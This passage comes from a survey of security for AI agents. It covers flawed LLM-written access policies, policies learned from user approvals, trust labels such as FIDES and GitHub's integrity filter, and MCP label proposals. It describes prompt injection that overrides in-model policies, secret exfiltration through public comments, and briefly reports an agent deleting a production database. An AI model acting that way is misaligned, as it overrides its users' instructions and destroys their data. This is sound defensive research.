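Newer models still make such mistakes. In *AIR* (2026), GPT-5 wrote rules that worked well overall without correction, but some fitted the examples too closely and others were too abstract. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found more dangerous errors when a model translated written policies directly into Rego. When a policy limited access to a record's owner, 60 percent of the translations left out that condition. When access depended on a record's status, 44 percent left out the condition. In one kind of error, "the assigned nurse" became any nurse. These policies run without an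 error message, so a hospital would notice the mistake only when the wrong person opened a file.

Models can label tools too. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 classify tools from their names, descriptions and input formats, and compared the results with labels from three people. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model matched the people's complete set of action labels for 69. Yan then simulated rules that forbade each type of action, and they missed 14 percent of the tools they should have stopped. At that rate, a rule against deletion would miss one or two of every ten tools that can delete something. The error rate may be lower in ordinary use, because the test included many deliberately difficult tools. But tools with deceptive descriptions, which the test did not include, could raise it.

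### Rules learned from past behaviour

A system can also learn a policy from users' past decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant should share in imagined situations involving health, money and entertainment. They built a model that predicts a person's choices from that person's earlier decisions and those of similar people.

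The model was right 85.1 percent of the time, and 94.4 percent when it answered only the cases where its confidence was highest. For someone with no earlier decisions, accuracy was 66.9 percent. An accuracy of 85 percent is low for a task that needs several decisions, because if errors were independent, the model would get ten in a row right only about 20 percent of the time (0.851¹⁰).

Even a correct prediction of what a user will approve can be unsafe. Wu and colleagues found that participants often granted too much or too little. Interviews and surveys of this kind cannot settle why people click "approve" in daily work, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and deadlines. A model trained on those approvals would then learn to approve requests that users accepted because they were tired or rushed.

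*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) instead derives rules from the agent's behaviour. The researchers recorded 60 normal runs of each of two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent, and generated rules from the tools, inputs and order of steps in those runs. The rules caught 18 of 20 violations and wrongly blocked 8 of 80 normal runs. When the researchers used only ten runs, the rule for writing files accepted any text.

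The method assumes that no attack occurs during the recording. AppArmor's learning mode had the same weakness. A learned rule can also be looser than it looks. This one, from the paper, controls which files the research assistant may read:

```
\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt
```

As printed, the rule lets the agent read nearly any text file whose path contains no spaces, although Abaev and colleagues describe it as limiting the agent to text files in the Cars and AI folders. The vertical bars separate three alternatives. The first two cover those folders, but the third, `[^\s]*`, matches any characters except spaces.

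### Checking what the model wrote

A reference monitor enforces a wrong policy as reliably as a right one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that most existing methods use a single unchecked model call to turn written requirements into policies, so nothing guarantees that the policies match the requirements.

Several research groups keep a person involved for this reason. For *Environment Steering* (2026), researchers corrected a model's policies for ten tasks by hand, then gave the model some of the corrected policies as examples for the remaining tasks. They still expected some policies to be too strict and others too loose. In *ActGov* (2026), a model may only propose rules. A solver checks that the new set of rules preserves certain safety conditions, and an administrator reviews it before it takes effect. The solver is exact but checks only the conditions that somebody wrote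 down. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends having other people write test cases and deliberately breaking rules to see whether the tests detect it.

Checking a policy should take less work than writing one. If someone translates a rule into plain language, a hospital manager who can't write the policy language Rego can still see that the rule mistakenly lets any nurse open a patient's file. But the reviewer has to look closely, and many people didn't when they approved AppArmor's rules for the Tetris game.

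Anthropic's data give some reason to think people would review a policy more carefully than a permission request. Users of Claude Code refuse only 3 percent of permission requests, but they reject 39 percent of the plans it presents before starting work. A policy is more like a plan because the user reviews it once, before anything has happened. But users may reject a plan simply because they want the work done differently, and a condition missing from a policy is harder to notice than a step they dislike in a plan.

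## What agent products had adopted by the end of 2026

Companies had to choose protections for their agents before most of this research on users existed. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang and colleagues catalogued 21 agent products as of April 2026, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Devin. They compared the protections in these products with those in 59 academic papers:

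| Protection | Products | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on scope, such as which folders or websites the agent may use | 16 | 4 |
| Approval of individual actions | 15 | 5 |
| Written policies | 14 | 13 |
| Trust labels on data or tools | 0 | 8 |
| Automatic checks that an action matches the user's request | 0 | 5 |

The figure for written policies is probably too high. The detailed list behind it has 14 entries but covers only 11 products, because three entries are parts of Claude Code and two are parts of Cursor. Wang and colleagues also found that five of the 14 policies are plain-language instructions to the model, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md file. Nothing outside the model enforces them, so a successful prompt injection can override them. The last row may be out of date, because Anthropic later made a mode with an AI classifier the default in Claude Code.

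### Why no product had trust labels

Wang and colleagues think the main obstacle is that labels do not match how users think about data. They argue that if the main obstacle were the effort of labelling, the easiest kinds would have reached products first. Two methods that require little labelling had not reached products. CaMeL can refuse anything that nobody has labelled, and the method by Siddiqui and colleagues needs labels only on inputs and destinations.

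This argument has a gap, because the survey counted only labels that users can see. Wang and colleagues left out Salesforce's Einstein Trust Layer because it labels data internally. But if user confusion were the obstacle, companies would be expected to ship internal labels, since hidden labels cannot confuse users. The survey also relied on public documents, which may not mention internal labels. The count of zero therefore means that the survey found no product that shows labels to its users, though some products may use them internally.

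Companies also had little time to adopt the easier methods. Both dated from late 2024 or 2025, whereas SELinux took four years to go from its first release to being on by default in Fedora. Lost utility may be another reason. CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks, which would rule it out for many products regardless of what users thought of labels. But lost utility cannot be the only reason. Wang and colleagues cite RTBAS, a research system that asks for approval only when an action seems risky. In its designers' tests, it stopped every targeted attack and lost 2 percent of utility, yet no product had adopted it.

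Later releases are a better test of the explanation. By the end of 2026, two of the surveyed products, Microsoft's Agent Framework and GitHub's Copilot CLI, had experimental support for labels.

### Labels that developers can switch on

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to the core Python package of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. The feature is experimental, and developers have to turn it on for each agent. Microsoft advises them to leave it out when all the data comes from one trusted source, when the agent has no dangerous tools, or when labelling would slow down a prototype. Developers can add FIDES to a finished prototype without changing its tools.

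Users of Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, can turn on its labels by starting it with `FIDES_IFC=true`. The agent then keeps one label for the whole conversation, updates it after each tool result and checks it before certain actions. Microsoft, which worked on the feature with GitHub, says it covers only some of the tools in GitHub's own MCP server and none from other servers. The feature would therefore offer little protection against instructions that arrive through a separate email server, for example.

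GitHub's MCP server can also label its results if the agent's software requests it. The labels block nothing by themselves. Enforcement takes place in a separate service, according to the labelling code's documentation, pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026).

None of these three features appears to have become a default by December 2026. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have released comparable labels in their own agents, although Google DeepMind designed CaMeL.

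### GitHub's filter for public repositories

One product, GitHub's Agentic Workflows, does use integrity labels by default. It entered public preview on 11 June 2026 (GitHub, 2026). A project's maintainers describe a recurring job in plain language, such as sorting new bug reports, and an agent carries it out automatically. A gateway between the agent and GitHub removes content from people the project has no reason to trust before the agent sees it.

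GitHub's documentation ranks content by who wrote it and whether the project has accepted it. On public repositories, the default setting lets only the top two levels through:

| Content | Level | Does the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|
| A code change that a maintainer has merged | merged | yes |
| A comment by one of the project's members | approved | yes |
| A bug report by a past contributor | unapproved | no |
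| A bug report by a stranger | none | no |
| The same report after a maintainer endorses it | approved | yes |

This is Biba's strict read rule, which Windows does not enforce. GitHub could enforce it because an agent can usually continue with a shorter list of comments, whereas many desktop programs fail if they cannot open a file. The agent's integrity level never drops, so one bad comment does not restrict everything it does afterwards.

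However, the default hides most of what strangers report to an open-source project. GitHub suggests lowering the minimum to "unapproved" for sorting community reports, but that still excludes strangers. For detecting spam, it suggests "none", provided that someone reviews the agent's output before it takes effect. If ten strangers report the same bug, an agent with the default setting could wrongly conclude that nobody has noticed it. The gateway logs what it removes, so someone who reads the log could catch the mistake.

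Maintainers endorse a report by adding a tag, such as "agent-approved", that they have already listed in the workflow's settings. An optional feature lets them use a thumbs-up instead. Either endorsement also covers any instruction hidden in the report.

GitHub already records who owns, belongs to and has contributed to each project, so nobody has to label the content by hand. UMIP similarly used existing Unix permissions to avoid labelling files. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains how the system could extend to other sources. A component called a guard contains the rules for labelling one source's data, and a reference monitor only compares the labels. Adding the project-tracking service Jira, for example, would require a new guard but no change to the monitor.

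So far the system enforces only integrity. It tracks secrecy labels but does not act on them, so the filter cannot stop an agent from copying text out of a private repository into a public one. Private repositories also get no integrity filter by default.

The filter gives some support to Wang and colleagues' explanation, because its levels follow distinctions maintainers already make. But GitHub also did the labelling itself, so this case cannot show whether the familiar terms or the saved effort mattered more.

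### The proposals to add labels to MCP

A shared standard could spread labels beyond the products of one or two companies. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog, five proposals for new tool hints were open in March 2026. GitHub and OpenAI wrote proposal 1913, on trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps while running MCP in their own products. It would label each response as well as each tool, and a session's sensitivity could rise but never fall (Model Context Protocol, 2026). ADEPT-50 had a similar rule in the 1960s, which locked users out of their own files.

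| Proposal | Status in March 2026 | On the interest group's April list? | Accepted or final by late November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913, trust and sensitivity | draft | yes | no |
| 1984, comprehensive tool annotations | draft | yes | no |
| 1561, unsafe output | proposal | no | no |
| 1560, secrets | proposal | no | no |
| 1487, trusted tools | proposal | no | no |

The interest group began work in April, led by the two people who wrote proposal 1913. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, it can make recommendations but cannot change the standard. The three smaller proposals may have lapsed, since under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, a proposal is closed after six months without a sponsor.

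A new version of the Model Context Protocol came out on 28 July 2026. Its *Key Changes* (2026) lists nine major and twelve minor changes, none of which adds a trust or sensitivity label. One new field can be set to "public" or "private", but it controls only whether shared caches may store a response.

The July version tightened authorization, the rules for whether an agent's software may use a particular server. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that these rules cover only the connection between the agent's software and the server. A server can confirm that a request comes from a user's agent without detecting that a stranger's email prompted it. As of August, Surapani and colleagues found no standard way to deploy checks on an agent's actions while it runs.

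In late November, the Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals still contained none of the five. Approval can be quick, since a proposal for an events extension dated 5 October was already final. Labels are harder to agree on because their meaning depends on where a tool runs. For example, "external" might mean outside the company's network or outside the user's computer.

Companies can meanwhile put flow labels in MCP's general-purpose field for extra information. Microsoft's prototypes do this, and the company plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal to add flow labels and policies to the protocol. Until the standard includes flow labels, only software written to look for Microsoft's labels will use them.

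### Who pays for labels and who benefits

The maker of a tool does the work of labelling it, but most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a company sells a tool that searches customer reviews and honestly labels the results "untrusted". FIDES may then stop an agent from making a payment after it has read the reviews. A competitor can avoid this by leaving its tool unlabelled, because FIDES treats unlabelled results as trusted. The labelled tool then seems worse, even though its label protects the user's bank account.

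Because MCP's defaults are cautious, a tool without hints may trigger confirmation prompts. This gives its maker a reason to add hints, but also to make the tool look safer than it is.

Companies that make agent software also have little reason to support labels first, because few tools supply any labels to act on. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, said of an early draft of proposal 1984 that it was unclear how the new hints would change the behavior of an agent's software. In March, no MCP software let users filter tools by their existing hints. The closest equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17 percent of users had turned on.

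MCP has also grown quickly without trust labels. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, a fourfold increase that year. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools created in public MCP repositories by February 2026. No single company controls these tools, whereas Google could write one policy for all Android apps because they run on its operating system.

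Making labels compulsory might not solve the problem, because developers can often avoid MCP by having an agent reach the same service through a command-line program. GitHub had to apply its integrity filter to its command-line tool, `gh`, as well as to its MCP server. According to MCP's blog, large companies want more hints than currently exist, but many developers of autonomous agents already see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes. A stricter standard might lead those developers to use command-line programs instead.

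Unusually, GitHub runs both the agents and the service that holds the data. It does the work of labeling the data and also benefits when the labels stop an attack on one of its customers. This probably explains why GitHub released labels before independent tool makers did.

### Why sandboxes and approvals came first

An agent's developer can add a sandbox without help from tool makers. The developer sets one boundary around everything the agent runs, often with a mechanism the operating system already has. On a Mac, Claude Code uses Apple's sandbox. Codex runs in a container without network access. Aider, another programming agent, has no sandbox. Approval prompts were also easy to add, because they need only a list of actions that require a person's consent.

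GitHub's Agentic Workflows now has integrity labels, but its first protection was a sandbox. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes this sandbox as a separate container with a firewall and explains that a container is not enough, because an agent that has read a secret can hide it in a public comment on GitHub, and the firewall cannot block GitHub without making the agent useless.

Sandboxes also tend to loosen over time, because each time a user chooses "always allow", the agent can do more. Wang and colleagues found that only two products, Cursor and OpenClaw, had a way to narrow an agent's scope again. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database, which they attribute to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live data during development work.

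Cloud platforms instead limit agents through roles. An agent on Amazon's Bedrock runs under a service role, and Amazon checks every call against that role's permissions. But when one agent asks another for help, the second uses the permissions granted to its role, and nothing limits those permissions to what the user's task needs. Hardy's compiler had the same kind of ambient authority. Surapani and colleagues see the same problem in approval prompts that show only "allow this action?", because the person approving cannot tell what authority they are lending or which text led to the request.

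Employers have started to take some of these decisions away from individual users. In September 2026, GitHub (2026) began a public preview of sandbox rules that a company sets centrally for Copilot in JetBrains programming tools. The rules cover files, network access and stored passwords, and employees cannot override them. This is mandatory access control based on whole folders and networks instead of labels. The same month, GitHub (2026) made Copilot's app and command-line agent apply a company's list of files to keep from the model.

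### Placing the releases on the four degrees of adoption

The highest degree that each protection had clearly reached by the end of 2026 was:

| Protection | Degree | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL and Progent | 1, code exists | research systems |
| Labels in GitHub's MCP server | 2, ships in a product | sent only on request |
| Labels in Copilot CLI | 2, ships in a product | experimental setting, some tools only |
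| FIDES in Agent Framework | 2, ships in a product | experimental, off by default |
| Central sandbox rules for Copilot | 2, ships in a product | preview, set by administrators |
| Integrity filter in Agentic Workflows | 3, on by default | public repositories only, in a preview |
| Sandboxes | 3, on by default | in some products |
| Approval prompts and rules | 4, outsiders write policies | users write their own "allow" rules |

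Proposal 1913 is not in the table because it is a draft standard, and other companies would still have to build products that follow it.

Approval rules reached the fourth degree partly because people wanted fewer prompts, and many of the rules they wrote allow almost anything. GitHub's filter could reach it more usefully, because a maintainer can set a policy by choosing one of four levels. But a maintainer who needs to see strangers' bug reports may choose "none", and the filter would then let an attacker's report through too, unless the maintainer had blocked the attacker's account.
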